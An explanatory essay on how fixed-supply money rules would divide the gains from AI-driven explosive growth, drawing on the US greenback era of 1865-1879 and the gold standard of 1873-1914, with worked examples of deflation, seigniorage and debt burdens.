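# Lessons from fixed-supply money for distributing wealth after transformative AI

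## How a money supply rule decides who gains from growth

A money supply rule is a standing limit on how much money an issuer can create. The Bitcoin software caps the number of coins at 21 million, while a central bank such as the US Federal Reserve can expand or shrink the supply of dollars at its discretion. Such rules affect the distribution of wealth because a growing economy needs more money, faster spending or lower prices to sell everything it produces. If the issuer creates more money, whoever receives it first gains purchasing power. Fixed-supply money, whose quantity is capped or nearly constant, instead benefits people who already hold it when prices fall.

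These gains have been small each year at the growth rates of the past two centuries. They would be much larger if AI sped up growth as much as some economists think it could.

### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Transformative AI is AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Explosive growth means total output growing roughly 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires world output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest earlier level, so a rebound from a disaster does not count. For comparison, the Federal Reserve's median projection for US growth in 2027 was 2.4 percent (The News International, *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast*, 2026).

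The case for growth at such rates starts from the scarcity of labour. Firms can build more machines but not more workers, so additional machines eventually run short of people to operate them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) models what happens once machines can replace workers. In its simplest case, output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, B the output of one worker and A the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output can then grow as fast as machines multiply, and the labour share (the part of total income paid as wages and other pay for work) falls toward zero. Natural resources slow this growth but do not stop it. If land and other fixed resources earn 5 percent of income, growth in the model settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress. With today's capital share of about a third,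 the multiple is about 1.5.

Erdil and Besiroglu use hardware costs and an estimate of the computation a human brain performs to calculate that an AI system doing one person's work would cost about $15,000. At that price, growth passes 30 percent if the economy reinvests a fifth of its output, a saving rate that Western countries have reached in the past. They put the odds of explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. A newer paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), adds feedback from automated research. In one of its simulations, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research elsewhere produces a singularity, the point where modelled growth becomes infinite, within six years.

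Other economists doubt that the whole economy would keep pace with its fastest parts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks that must all be done, so the slowest tasks limit total output. They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks making up a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18 percent. Growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075 in their main projection, but approaches 10 percent by 2040 if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, but consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. Economists surveyed by Karger,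 Kuusela and colleagues (2026) for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected growth of 3.5 percent by 2050 even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

A growth rate of 30 percent is therefore a hard test for a money rule and well above what most economists forecast. Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about how much capable AI would speed up the economy than about how fast AI would progress.

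### Money, the monetary base and the price level

People use money to measure value, make payments and store purchasing power. King (2016), in *On the Use of Computer Programs as Money*, traces its forms from commodities such as barley and silver, through paper that banks would exchange for gold, to fiat money, which has value by government decree and can't be redeemed from its issuer for anything else. Most money today consists of bank deposits, and banks create most of those when they make loans, by crediting the borrower's account.

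The monetary base is the money that a currency's issuer creates itself, unlike bank deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures* (2026) defines the dollar's monetary base as currency in circulation plus the balances that banks hold at the Federal Reserve. It was about $5.3 trillion in November 2025 (FRED, 2025). A supply rule usually applies to the base, but deposits can still expand on top of it. This is one reason a cap on the base does not fix the total amount of money that people spend.

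Economists connect money to prices with the quantity equation:

MV = PY

In the equation MV = PY, M is the quantity of money and V is its velocity, the number of times a unit of money is spent on output in a year. P is the average price of output and Y is the amount of output. MV is total spending and PY is the value of everything sold, so the two are equal by definition. Making predictions from the equation requires an assumption about how V behaves. The figures below use the usual assumption that V stays constant.

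If M and V are both constant, total spending is constant, so the price level must fall as output rises. When output grows at a rate g, next year's price level is this year's divided by 1 + g. With 3 percent growth, prices fall by 2.9 percent (1/1.03 = 0.971). With 30 percent growth, they fall by 23 percent (1/1.30 = 0.769), rather than 30 percent, because a 23 percent fall already lets the same money buy 30 percent more. These falls compound over several years.

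| Output growth per year | Price change after one year | Price change after ten years | Time for prices to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | −2.9 percent | −26 percent | 23 years |
| 10 percent | −9.1 percent | −61 percent | 7.3 years |
| 30 percent | −23.1 percent | −93 percent | 2.6 years |

These figures are for average prices, and AI would probably not move all prices together. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, expects computers, robots and human labour to become cheaper relative to other things, while energy, food and housing may become more expensive. A household that spends most of its income on rent could benefit little from a 23 percent fall in average prices. No money supply rule changes that, because it affects the general price level but not the scarcity of land.

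### How well the constant-velocity assumption holds

Schwartz (1987), in *Secular Price Change in Historical Perspective*, compared money, output and prices from classical Greece to the early 1930s. She found that prices tend to follow the ratio of money to output over long periods. In the third quarter of the fourteenth century, the plague cut Europe's population and output while the money supply was rising, and prices went up. In the last quarter, population and output recovered with no significant change in the money supply, and prices fell by about 1 percent a year in both England and France. That is roughly the pattern of a fixed-supply money in a growing economy, although this growth came from a rising population, with little contribution from better technology.

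Prices follow the money supply only loosely, however. Between 1542 and July 1551, Henry VIII and Edward VI debased the English coinage, and the estimated money supply rose by about 156 percent while prices rose by only 66 percent. When the crown marked down the silver coins in August 1551, the estimated money supply fell by almost half, but prices did not change comparably. Schwartz thought the episode contradicted her hypothesis, though she allowed that poor statistics or shifts in velocity might explain it.

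Schwartz also identified a regular departure from constant velocity: once people expect prices to fall, they spend money more slowly, which pushes prices down further. The effect could be strong under explosive growth, since people have good reason to delay spending when a coin buys 30 percent more every year. If velocity dropped by a tenth in a year of 30 percent growth, prices would fall by 31 percent instead of 23. It is hard to say how much velocity would drop, because Schwartz's evidence comes mostly from much slower price changes. In most of it, the abrupt change was also in the money supply, rather than in output as it would be under explosive growth.

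### Productivity-driven and demand-driven deflation

Deflation is a sustained fall in the general price level. The quantity equation allows for two kinds. Prices fall in productivity-driven deflation because the economy produces more while total spending does not fall, and in demand-driven deflation because total spending shrinks.

A fall in prices affects firms and workers differently depending on whether it comes from higher output or lower spending. Suppose an economy produces 100 baskets of goods a year and sells them for one coin each. Its firms take in 100 coins and pay 60 of them in wages. If output rises to 130 baskets and spending stays at 100 coins, the price of a basket falls to 0.77 coins. Firms still take in 100 coins and can still pay 60 in wages, and each coin now buys more. If output instead stays at 100 baskets and spending drops to 77 coins, the price also falls to 0.77,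 but firms have only 17 coins left after paying the same wages, down from 40. Many would cut wages or jobs, and people who lose their pay spend less, so output may start to fall as well.

Both kinds of deflation can occur under a fixed money supply, because V can drop even when M cannot. Real episodes often mix the two. Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish (2004), in *Good versus Bad Deflation*, used a statistical model to separate the causes of falling prices under the gold standard of the late nineteenth century. They found that both a growing supply of goods and shortages of money contributed. The shortages had little effect on output, in sharp contrast to the Great Depression, so they concluded that the nineteenth-century deflation was "primarily good". This conclusion concerns output and leaves open how the gains were divided. A farmer with a fixed mortgage could lose from a deflation that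 did not harm the economy as a whole.

AI could bring on both kinds at once, because it would raise output and might also take income away from people who spend most of what they earn. One of Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth is that someone must buy the output. The most detailed recent scenarios, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), are of little help on this point because their model leaves out the feedback from lost jobs to lower spending. In the most extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent by 2030 and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent.

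### How far different supplies can follow output

Monetary systems differ in how much the money supply (M) can respond when output (Y) grows. A capped supply, such as Bitcoin's, cannot grow past its limit whatever happens to output. A reserve-backed supply can grow only as its reserve grows, such as the gold held under a gold standard. A currency board has to hold foreign reserves against its monetary base and exchange the two at a fixed rate. A central bank can expand or contract an adjustable supply by its own decision, often to meet a target such as low inflation.

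Neither gold nor a currency board keeps the money supply fixed as output grows. Miners keep adding to the stock of gold, and a currency board issues more of its own money whenever people bring it foreign currency. Both systems are still useful evidence about rule-bound money, because the issuer has little control over the supply.

A money supply rule also lasts only as long as somebody keeps it. French kings set the maximum number of livres, the French unit of account, that mints could strike from a fixed weight of silver. They changed it 32 times over the fourteenth century, and it ranged from 2.9 to 125. English kings rarely changed their silver coins, and only by small amounts. Schwartz reports that wheat prices in the two countries usually moved differently in each country's own money, but much more alike when converted into money of constant silver content. Using silver therefore did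 not by itself protect people who held French coins.

### Who receives the gain: a worked example

The economy with 100 baskets can also show why the choice of rule matters. Suppose its monetary base is 20 coins, equal to 20 percent of annual output, so velocity is 5. Output then grows by 30 percent, to 130 baskets, and velocity does not change.

To keep the price of a basket at one coin, the issuer has to raise total spending to 130 coins. That takes a base of 130/5, or 26 coins, so the issuer creates six new ones. Whoever receives them first can buy six baskets, equal to 6 percent of the starting year's output. This gain in purchasing power from newly created money is called seigniorage. King notes that governments often charged a fee for making coins, which is what the word originally meant. The first recipient may be a treasury, a bank or a gold miner. The issuer may also divide the new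 money equally among everyone, which is called an issuance dividend. With 100 inhabitants, each would get 0.06 of a coin.

If the supply is instead fixed at 20 coins, spending stays at 100 coins, the price of a basket falls to 0.77 coins, and the 20 coins that used to buy 20 baskets now buy 26. Holders gain the same six baskets, divided in proportion to their holdings. Someone who owns no coins gains nothing, while someone who owns a tenth of them gains 0.6 of a basket, ten times what an equal dividend would have paid.

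The two amounts match because a larger economy needs money with more total purchasing power under either rule. In both cases people end the year with coins worth 26 baskets. Under stable prices, they have to give up six baskets' worth of goods to get the new coins, and the first recipient of those coins consumes the goods. With a fixed supply, prices fall, so holders gain the extra purchasing power without giving up any goods.

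If velocity is constant, the new money needed each year to keep prices stable, as a share of output, equals the ratio of the monetary base to annual output multiplied by the growth rate. With a base equal to 20 percent of output, that is 0.6 percent of output at 3 percent growth and 2 percent at 10 percent growth. For the US base of $5.3 trillion, it would be about $160 billion in a year of 3 percent growth and about $1.6 trillion in a year of 30 percent growth.

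Bank deposits do not add to this sum in the same way. When prices fall, a deposit buys more, but borrowers must also give up more purchasing power to repay the loans that back it, so gains and losses within the private economy largely cancel. Falling prices can still move a great deal of wealth from debtors to creditors.

The result also depends on constant velocity. If people in the fixed-supply economy responded to falling prices by spending more slowly, and velocity fell from 5 to 4.5, the price of a basket would fall to 0.69 coins and the holders' gain would rise from six baskets to almost nine. The economy would produce the same amount in either case.

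Even then, the money rule does not determine who gets most of the growth. Output rose by 30 baskets, and at constant velocity the choice between a fixed supply and new money determines who gets six of them. The other 24 are paid out as wages, profits and rents, which taxes and shared ownership of capital can redistribute. If AI drives down the labour share as Trammell and Korinek expect, a growing part of those 24 would go to the owners of machines and land.

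How a rule affects people with debts, contracts and political power can't be worked out from the arithmetic, so it has to be studied through historical cases. The same three questions apply to each case: what happened to prices, wages and debts while the rule was in force, who received the gains, and who could change the rule?

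## The United States, 1865 to 1879: an economy that grew into a nearly constant supply of paper money

The United States after the Civil War is the closest historical case of a large economy growing fast on a nearly constant stock of government money. In 1862 the federal government stopped exchanging its money for gold and began paying for the war with paper notes called greenbacks. The notes were legal tender, so creditors had to accept them as payment for debts. At their lowest point, in July 1864, a greenback dollar bought less than 37 cents' worth of gold in New York, according to *Greenback Resumption and Silver Risk* (Calomiris, 1992). Greenbacks replaced gold in everyday use except on the Pacific coast, where an 1863 California law let creditors refuse them at face value.

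After the war most politicians wanted to return to gold at the prewar price of $20.67 an ounce, which they called resumption. Gold still cost about 50 percent more than that in mid-1865, so greenback prices in general had to fall. To lower them, Congress passed the Contraction Act in April 1866, which told the Treasury to retire greenbacks. *Three Great American Disinflations* (Bordo, Erceg and colleagues) reports that the monetary base fell by about 20 percent between 1865 and 1867. Prices dropped sharply, the economy suffered, and indebted farmers were among the worst hit. Congress halted the retirements in 1868. From then on, supporters of resumption planned to hold the currency roughly constant and let prices drift down as output rose, which *Not Just the Great Contraction* (Bordo and Rockoff, 2013) describes as letting the economy "grow up to the currency".

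### Money, output, prices and wages

Most of the monetary base was greenbacks, issued by the Treasury, and national bank notes, issued by federally chartered private banks. The banks backed their notes with government bonds, and the government guaranteed the notes. Greenbacks and national bank notes always traded at the same value. The figures below come from *Understanding Greenback Inflation and Deflation* (Calomiris, 1985), and the price and output columns are calculated from the ratios in that paper.

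| June | Greenbacks ($ million) | National bank notes ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Wholesale prices (1869 = 100) | Real output (1869 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1865 | 379 | 146 | 525 | 108 | 72 |
| 1867 | 319 | 287 | 606 | 108 | 86 |
| 1869 | 315 | 292 | 607 | 100 | 100 |
| 1873 | 348 | 339 | 687 | 90 | 136 |
| 1875 | 350 | 341 | 690 | 80 | 139 |
| 1878 | 321 | 312 | 633 | 60 | 170 |

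Calomiris's total rises between 1865 and 1867, while the monetary base shrinks in Bordo and colleagues' figures. Calomiris leaves out interest-bearing notes that were also legal tender, which probably explains much of the difference.

From 1869 to 1878 paper currency grew by 4 percent, while output grew by about 70 percent and wholesale prices fell by 40 percent. Output estimates for this period are rough, and the series in the table jumps by 13 percent in its last year. Bordo and colleagues use a broader price measure and estimate that prices fell by 30 percent over the decade to 1879, while output grew by 4 to 5 percent a year. Both sets of figures fit the quantity equation fairly well. If the monetary base grows by 4 percent over ten years and velocity is constant, prices should fall by 30 percent if output grows by 4 percent a year, and by 36 percent if it grows by 5 percent a year.

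Bank deposits kept growing, so the wider money stock that includes them grew much faster than the base, though still more slowly than output. *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's standard account of the period, estimates that this wider stock rose from about $1.3 billion in 1869 to about $1.7 billion in 1879, or between 2 and 3 percent a year.

The Federal Reserve's *Milton Friedman and Data Adjustment, Accessible Data* (2017) reproduces their velocity figures, which fell from 4.98 in 1873 to 4.46 in 1875, after a financial panic, and then rose to 5.13 in 1879. People spent money about a tenth more slowly in the slump, but they did not keep slowing down as prices declined. Prices fell by an average of 3 or 4 percent a year, and the resulting incentive to delay spending seems to have been too weak to outweigh other influences.

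Wages are harder to follow year by year. Long (1960, *The Course of Money Wages during 1860-1890*) estimates that daily money wages rose by roughly 50 percent in manufacturing and 60 percent in the building trades between 1860 and 1890. Long (1960, *Summary and Conclusions*) also found that the cost of living had returned to its prewar level by 1890, so real wages in manufacturing rose by about half too. This long-run gain hides the slump after 1873, when many employers cut money wages. One such cut, on the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad in July 1877, set off strikes across much of the country.

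Bordo and colleagues attribute the strong growth of the 1870s to a slow, fairly predictable fall in prices. In their model, a government that people trust can lower the price level with little damage if it takes at least three to four years. If spending stayed constant while output grew 30 percent a year, prices would fall by 30 percent in about 16 months. The model may exaggerate the danger of such a fast fall, because it describes deflation caused by a central bank tightening money rather than by rising productivity.

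### Whether the money supply or expectations moved prices

Friedman and Schwartz argued that causation ran from money to prices, and from prices to the greenback's value in gold. Output grew faster than the money supply, so prices fell until a paper dollar was worth a gold one. Bordo (1989), in *The Contribution of "A Monetary History of the United States, 1867-1960"*, notes that they attributed this mainly to economic growth and very little to deliberate government policy.

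Calomiris reverses the order. People valued a greenback partly for what it might be worth in gold one day, so its value depended on how likely they thought resumption was. Suppose the price level will be 1 if the government has resumed by some future date and a higher number, P′, if it has not. If a is the probability of resumption by then, the expected price level is:

a × 1 + (1 − a) × P′

If P′ is 1.5 and good news raises a from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected price level drops from 1.25 to 1.10, even though the Treasury has withdrawn no notes. Today's prices fall too, because notes that are expected to buy more later are worth more now. The quantity of notes then followed prices, because national banks issued notes only when it was profitable.

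To test this, Calomiris measured how the two kinds of notes moved together. Banks held greenbacks as reserves, so if greenbacks controlled the money supply, bank notes should have risen and fallen with them. They tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.29 in the same year and −0.58 with earlier greenback totals. This evidence is weak because it covers only fifteen years, and because the Treasury was retiring greenbacks to offset new bank notes, which could produce a similar pattern. Stronger evidence comes from January 1875, when Congress removed the legal ceiling on bank notes. Banks evidently did not want to issue more, since they cut their notes from $341 million that June to $301 million two years later.

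The price of gold also responded to news. Bordo describes a test by Phelps, who listed thirteen important financial events of the greenback era. The exchange rate moved in line with expected future money growth in seven of them, and in line with fiscal news in all thirteen. *Greenback-Gold Returns and Expectations of Resumption, 1862-1879* finds from daily data that the gold price became less volatile after Congress set a date for resumption in 1875. Calomiris found that changes in prices and the exchange rate tended to come before changes in the money stock.

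Bordo objected that researchers choose such events with hindsight, and that people at the time may have thought other news more important. He also noted that Calomiris does not explain how fiscal news changed the supply of and demand for foreign exchange. If the money supply simply adapted to prices, the ratio between the wider money stock and the base should have been unstable, but Bordo cites ample evidence that it was stable. *The Floating Dollar in the Greenback Period* (Officer, 1981) found that relative price levels, adjusted for interest rates, best explain the dollar's exchange rate. That does not settle the dispute, since both sides link prices to the exchange rate and disagree about which moved first.

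The evidence favours Calomiris on the greenback's short-run swings. It does much less to distinguish the two accounts over the whole decade, because prices would fall either if people believed the government would redeem greenbacks in gold or if output grew faster than the money supply. Growth also made the promise of redemption easier to believe, because the government could keep it without repeating the contraction of 1866. With a fixed-supply money that nobody promises to redeem, the economy would still grow, but people would have no agreed value on which to base their expectations.

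### Debtors, bondholders and people holding notes

A 30 percent fall in prices raises the real burden of a fixed debt by 43 percent (1/0.70 = 1.43). If crop prices fell as much as the average, a farmer who borrowed $1,000 in 1869 and still owed it in 1879 had to sell about 43 percent more crops to repay it. The lender gained what the farmer lost, unless both had expected prices to fall and agreed on a lower interest rate as a result.

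Many people seem to have expected the deflation. In 1869, railroad bonds payable in greenbacks yielded slightly less than Treasury bonds payable in gold, which makes sense if investors thought greenbacks would gain value. Bordo and colleagues also compared futures prices for pork, corn, wheat and lard between 1871 and 1878 with the prices that followed. The futures prices were off by about 10 percent on average, but they were not consistently too high. Those contracts lasted only four or five months, however, so they are weak evidence of what a farmer with a ten-year mortgage expected. Calomiris concludes from bond yields that investors anticipated much of the deflation, with some doubts in 1871, 1873–74 and early 1876. People who had taken out long loans at wartime prices and interest rates probably had the least protection.

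The government's bonds caused the angriest dispute. In July 1864, $370 in gold bought about $1,000 in greenbacks, which an investor could use to buy a $1,000 bond. Repayment in gold would turn the $370 into $1,000 in gold, before counting interest. For the most common wartime bonds, the law promised interest in gold but did not say which money the government would use to repay the principal. In the 1868 election, many Democrats campaigned to repay it in greenbacks. The Public Credit Act of 1869 pledged repayment in gold, at the taxpayers' expense. The largest gains went to those who had bought early, when the government might still have lost the war. Someone who bought the same bond in 1869 paid a price that already reflected better prospects.

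People holding notes gained too, because a 30 percent fall in prices raised the purchasing power of the $607 million in circulation by about $260 million at 1869 prices. That gain was modest compared with the amounts at stake in debt contracts. The federal debt alone was about $2.6 billion in 1869, more than four times the stock of notes.

### Who changed the rule

Politicians could always change the supply of greenbacks. In 1871 a Treasury policy change suggested that more notes might follow, but the Treasury quickly reversed it to restore confidence. After the panic of 1873, greenbacks in circulation rose from $348 million to $371 million within a year, and Congress passed a bill to raise the limit to $400 million. President Ulysses Grant vetoed it in April 1874. Calomiris estimates that investors then became more confident of resumption.

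In January 1875 Congress passed the Resumption Act, which committed the Treasury to exchange greenbacks for gold from January 1, 1879. Bordo and colleagues treat the 1869 pledge as setting a ten-year timetable, but Calomiris finds no timetable in law before 1875. If Calomiris is right, borrowers in the early 1870s had less warning than the smooth fall in prices suggests.

The Resumption Act also let the Treasury retire greenbacks as banks issued new notes. Bordo reports Timberlake's argument that successive Treasury secretaries used this to shrink the currency, because they counted the notes that banks issued and ignored those they withdrew. Greenbacks and bank notes together fell by 11 percent between 1874 and 1878, so the last years before resumption involved some contraction of the currency as well as economic growth.

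Opponents tried to repeal the act before the 1876 election. That August the House voted 106 to 86 to postpone resumption, with 93 members abstaining, but Calomiris considers the vote a political gesture. The Democrats had already nominated Samuel Tilden, who supported gold, as did Rutherford Hayes, the Republican who won. In May 1878 Congress ordered the Treasury to stop retiring greenbacks, which froze the total at $346.7 million. Resumption began on schedule seven months later.

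The Supreme Court twice changed the rule for repaying debts without changing the quantity of money. In February 1870, in Hepburn v. Griswold, it ruled that creditors did not have to accept greenbacks for debts made before the notes became legal tender in 1862. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who had issued the first greenbacks as Treasury secretary, wrote the opinion. President Grant appointed two new justices, and in May 1871, in Knox v. Lee, the court reversed itself by five votes to four. Debtors could again repay these older debts in paper worth less than gold. In 1884, in Juilliard v. Greenman, the court let Congress issue legal tender notes in peacetime as well, which left the quantity of paper money almost entirely to elected politicians.

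## The gold standard, 1873 to 1914: falling prices, farm debt and new gold

When the United States resumed gold payments in 1879, it joined a system that already included Britain and Germany. Each government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold, so the money supply depended on how much gold the country's banks and treasury could obtain and keep, rather than on a quantity set by a legislature. Prices in the main gold-standard countries fell from about 1873 to 1896, then rose until the First World War.

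### How gold set the money supply

Convertibility, the promise to exchange currency for gold, limited how many notes a bank or treasury could issue, because holders could demand gold for them and drain the issuer's reserve. Gold also moved between countries. If American prices rose above British ones, Americans bought more from Britain and paid partly in gold. American banks then had smaller reserves and lent less, which lowered American prices, while the gold arriving in London raised British prices.

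National price levels therefore moved together, and a single country on gold had little control over its own. Barsky and Summers (1985), in *Gibson's Paradox and the Gold Standard*, calculated a correlation of 0.94 between British and French wholesale prices from 1870 to 1913, and of 0.85 between British and American prices.

Most money consisted of notes and deposits that banks backed only partly with gold. If banks hold $1 in gold for every $5 of notes and deposits, another $1 million in gold can support another $5 million of money. The ratio also changed. Cagan (1965), in *The Cause-and-Effect Relation between Money, Prices, and Output*, attributed 68 percent of the growth in the US money stock from 1875 to 1917 to the monetary base. Most of the rest came from people keeping less of their money as cash and more in banks. *International Gold Standard without Gold* cites the economist Robert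 Triffin's view that only a massive expansion of notes and deposits kept nineteenth-century prices from falling indefinitely.

Falling prices also encourage gold mining. The economist Robert Barro included this response in a 1979 model of the gold standard, and Barsky and Summers use a close variant in which

ΔG = γ(1/P, G)

Here ΔG is the gold that miners produce in a year, P is the price level and G is the gold already mined. Since the government fixes the money price of gold, 1/P measures what an ounce can buy. The function γ rises with 1/P, and it falls with G because miners use up the easiest ores first. If gold sells for $20.67 an ounce, a mine that would have to spend $22 to produce an ounce stays shut. If all other prices fall by 20 percent, the cost drops to $17.60 and the mine can open at a profit of about $3 an ounce. The new gold reaches the banks, the money supply grows and prices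 stop falling. People may also turn gold jewellery into coin, since coin now buys more.

This mechanism may not return prices to their old level. Chappell and Dowd (1997), in *A Simple Model of the Gold Standard*, found that the long-run price level falls as real income grows and rises as mining technology improves, so a growing economy on gold has stable prices only if mining technology happens to improve fast enough to offset income growth.

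### Prices, output and wages

Gold mining did not keep up with demand in the early 1870s, as Germany and several other countries moved from silver to gold. By 1874 the value of gold had risen above its historical upper limit of 16 times its weight in silver, according to David Glasner's blog Uneasy Money. Countries still on silver began refusing to coin it, and the move to gold was more or less complete by 1880. World gold production stayed low and roughly constant from 1870 to 1890, as Bordo and colleagues show in their study of good and bad deflation.

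The price and wage figures below come from Schwartz. The real wage column is the difference between them.

| 1873–96, percent per year | Prices | Money wages | Real wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (from 1869) | −1.8 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| Britain | −1.7 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Germany | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

Over the whole period, American prices fell by almost 40 percent and real wages rose by nearly half, although money wages declined slightly. These figures include the greenback decade. Output also grew by 2 to 3 percent a year in many countries, according to the account titled *1873-96*.

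Cagan's figures imply that US wholesale prices then rose by about 45 percent between 1895 and 1913, or 2.2 percent a year. Output growth sped up slightly in the United States and Britain and slowed slightly in Germany, so the change from deflation to inflation had no uniform effect on growth. Real wages may have grown more slowly than before. In Schwartz's data from 1896 to 1920, money wages outpaced prices by 0.8 percentage points a year in the United States and 0.5 in Britain, but those years include the wartime inflation, so the comparison is unreliable for the peacetime gold standard.

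### How far productivity explains the deflation

Total American spending probably held up over the whole period, as it does when rising productivity causes deflation. Money wages per worker fell only slightly while the number of workers grew, so total wages must have risen. The money stock also grew for most of the period, as Cagan's figures show. Each row compares the average over one business cycle with the average over the next, which removes most of the effect of ordinary booms and slumps.

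| United States | Wholesale prices, percent per year | Money stock, percent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1882–87 | −3.3 | 5.0 |
| 1887–90 | −0.3 | 4.9 |
| 1890–93 | −3.0 | 5.7 |
| 1893–95 | −3.5 | 0.9 |
| 1895–99 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| 1899–1902 | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| 1902–07 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 1907–10 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| 1910–13 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

Until 1893 prices fell even though the money stock was growing by about 5 percent a year, because output rose and velocity declined. Schwartz notes that US velocity also declined when prices were rising, so deflation was probably not the main reason velocity fell.

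The deflation from 1893 to 1895 was different because it was driven by a fall in demand. In the panic of 1893, depositors demanded cash and banks held on to their reserves, so the same amount of gold supported less money. Money growth almost stopped, prices fell faster than in any other period in the table, and the country went through a severe recession. Cagan found that prices moved mostly after such panics rather than before them, which suggests that the panics caused much of the fall. Average real wages understate the harm because they leave out people who lost their jobs.

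Bordo and colleagues reached their favourable verdict by studying the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1913. Their model separates changes in the money supply from changes in productive capacity and temporary changes in spending. In all three countries, prices followed the money supply. Output followed productive capacity almost entirely in Britain and Germany and mostly in the United States, where changes in the money supply also noticeably affected output in several years.

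The result for prices is compatible with a deflation that came largely from rising output, although it seems to rule out productivity as a cause. The model assumes that higher productivity cannot change a country's price level permanently, because cheaper goods attract gold from abroad until prices recover. That is reasonable for one country, but the world as a whole cannot import gold. If output grows faster than the gold stock everywhere, this appears in the model as a shortage of money in every country.

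Other work on the period is less favourable. Bordo and Redish found in *Is Deflation depressing?* that changes in the money supply affected output more in Canada than in the United States. *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold* finds both good and bad deflation in the United States. Overall, the evidence supports the view that the deflation was driven mostly by productivity, and that bank panics interrupted it and made it worse.

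### A farm mortgage in bushels of wheat

American farmers received about a dollar for a bushel of wheat around 1880 and about 50 cents in 1894, near the bottom of the market. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 in 1880 owed the value of 1,000 bushels. If he still owed the full amount in 1894, he needed 2,000 bushels to repay it. His annual interest, at a constant 8 percent, rose from 80 bushels to 160.

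The gold standard was responsible for only part of this. If general prices fell by Schwartz's average of 1.8 percent a year, they fell 22 percent over the 14 years, which would have raised the debt from 1,000 bushels to about 1,290. The other 710 bushels came from wheat falling in price relative to other goods, as railways and steamships brought grain from new farmland to market. A faster-growing money supply could have kept average prices stable, but wheat would still have become cheaper relative to other goods.

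Many farm mortgages lasted only about five years. Over that time, deflation of 1.8 percent a year adds 9 percent to the real value of a debt, and a farmer who renewed the loan could negotiate a new interest rate. Timing mattered a great deal, because someone who borrowed in 1890 faced a much steeper fall in prices than someone who borrowed in 1887.

### Whether interest rates allowed for falling prices

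Deflation transfers wealth from borrowers to lenders when interest rates don't account for it. If a borrower and a lender both expect prices to fall by 2 percent a year, and the lender wants a real return of 6 percent, they can agree on an interest rate of about 4 percent. The borrower repays dollars that buy more but pays less interest. If neither expects the fall and they agree on 6 percent, the loan costs the borrower about 8 percent in real terms.

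British data suggest that interest rates made little allowance for changes in prices. *Forecasting Pre-WWI Inflation* compares average rates before and after prices began to rise. The real rates in the table are calculated from the paper's figures. Consols were British government bonds with no repayment date.

| Britain, percent per year | 1870–96 | 1897–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | −0.6 | 0.9 |
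| Three-month interest rate | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Yield on consols | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Real three-month rate | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Real yield on consols | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Prices fell much less by this measure than by Schwartz's, which starts near the peak of 1873 and approximates retail prices. Even so, inflation rose by 1.5 percentage points between the two periods while interest rates barely moved. Lenders gained while prices were falling, and borrowers gained afterwards. In 1906 the economist Irving Fisher, who had developed the theory that interest rates adjust for expected price changes, sharply criticized its fit to these years.

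Lenders and borrowers had a good reason for failing to adjust. Barsky and Summers found that one year's inflation was almost no help in predicting the next year's. The best simple forecast was therefore that prices would stay the same, and most people could recognize a long decline only after it had happened.

In the United States, long-term bond yields did fall, by about 4 percentage points between 1869 and 1899 on Schwartz's figures. Some of that may reflect expected deflation, but investors may also have come to see railroads as safer borrowers. Bordo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether people expected the deflation. They infer from its small effect on output that people largely anticipated it, then suggest that it was unpopular because it was largely unanticipated. The British interest rates are more consistent with the view that it was largely unanticipated.

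Deflation was certainly unpopular. Workers in all three countries did not see falling prices as compensation for lower money wages, even where their real wages were rising. Bordo and colleagues report that many American farmers believed crop prices were falling faster than the prices of the manufactured goods they bought.

### South African gold and the cyanide process

Prospectors found gold on the Witwatersrand in South Africa in 1886. The deposits were enormous, but much of the ore contained too little gold to extract profitably by existing methods. In 1887, chemists in Glasgow patented a process that used weak cyanide to dissolve the gold in crushed ore and zinc to recover it. Mines on the Witwatersrand began using the process in 1890. Miners also found new deposits in Australia and, from 1896, in the Klondike region of Canada. Encyclopedia of Money's *Gold Rushes* (2010) reports that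 the US monetary gold stock more than doubled between 1890 and 1900.

Some of this new gold was the response to falling prices that Barro's model predicts. Bordo and colleagues cite Hugh Rockoff's argument that gold's high purchasing power explains the rise in production. Their statistical tests did not reject the view that the gold supply was independent of prices, though one puzzling result suggested that low prices had increased gold production somewhat. Luck must also have played a part, since no incentive could have created a deposit as large as the Witwatersrand.

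The response was slow in either case. Prices began falling in 1873, but the gold stock did not start growing quickly until the mid-1890s. Cagan concluded that this delay made gold a poor means of stabilising prices. He also argued that new gold more likely raised prices in the 1890s than the reverse. Lower prices raise gold output only after years of delay, so they cannot explain why gold and prices turned upward at the same time.

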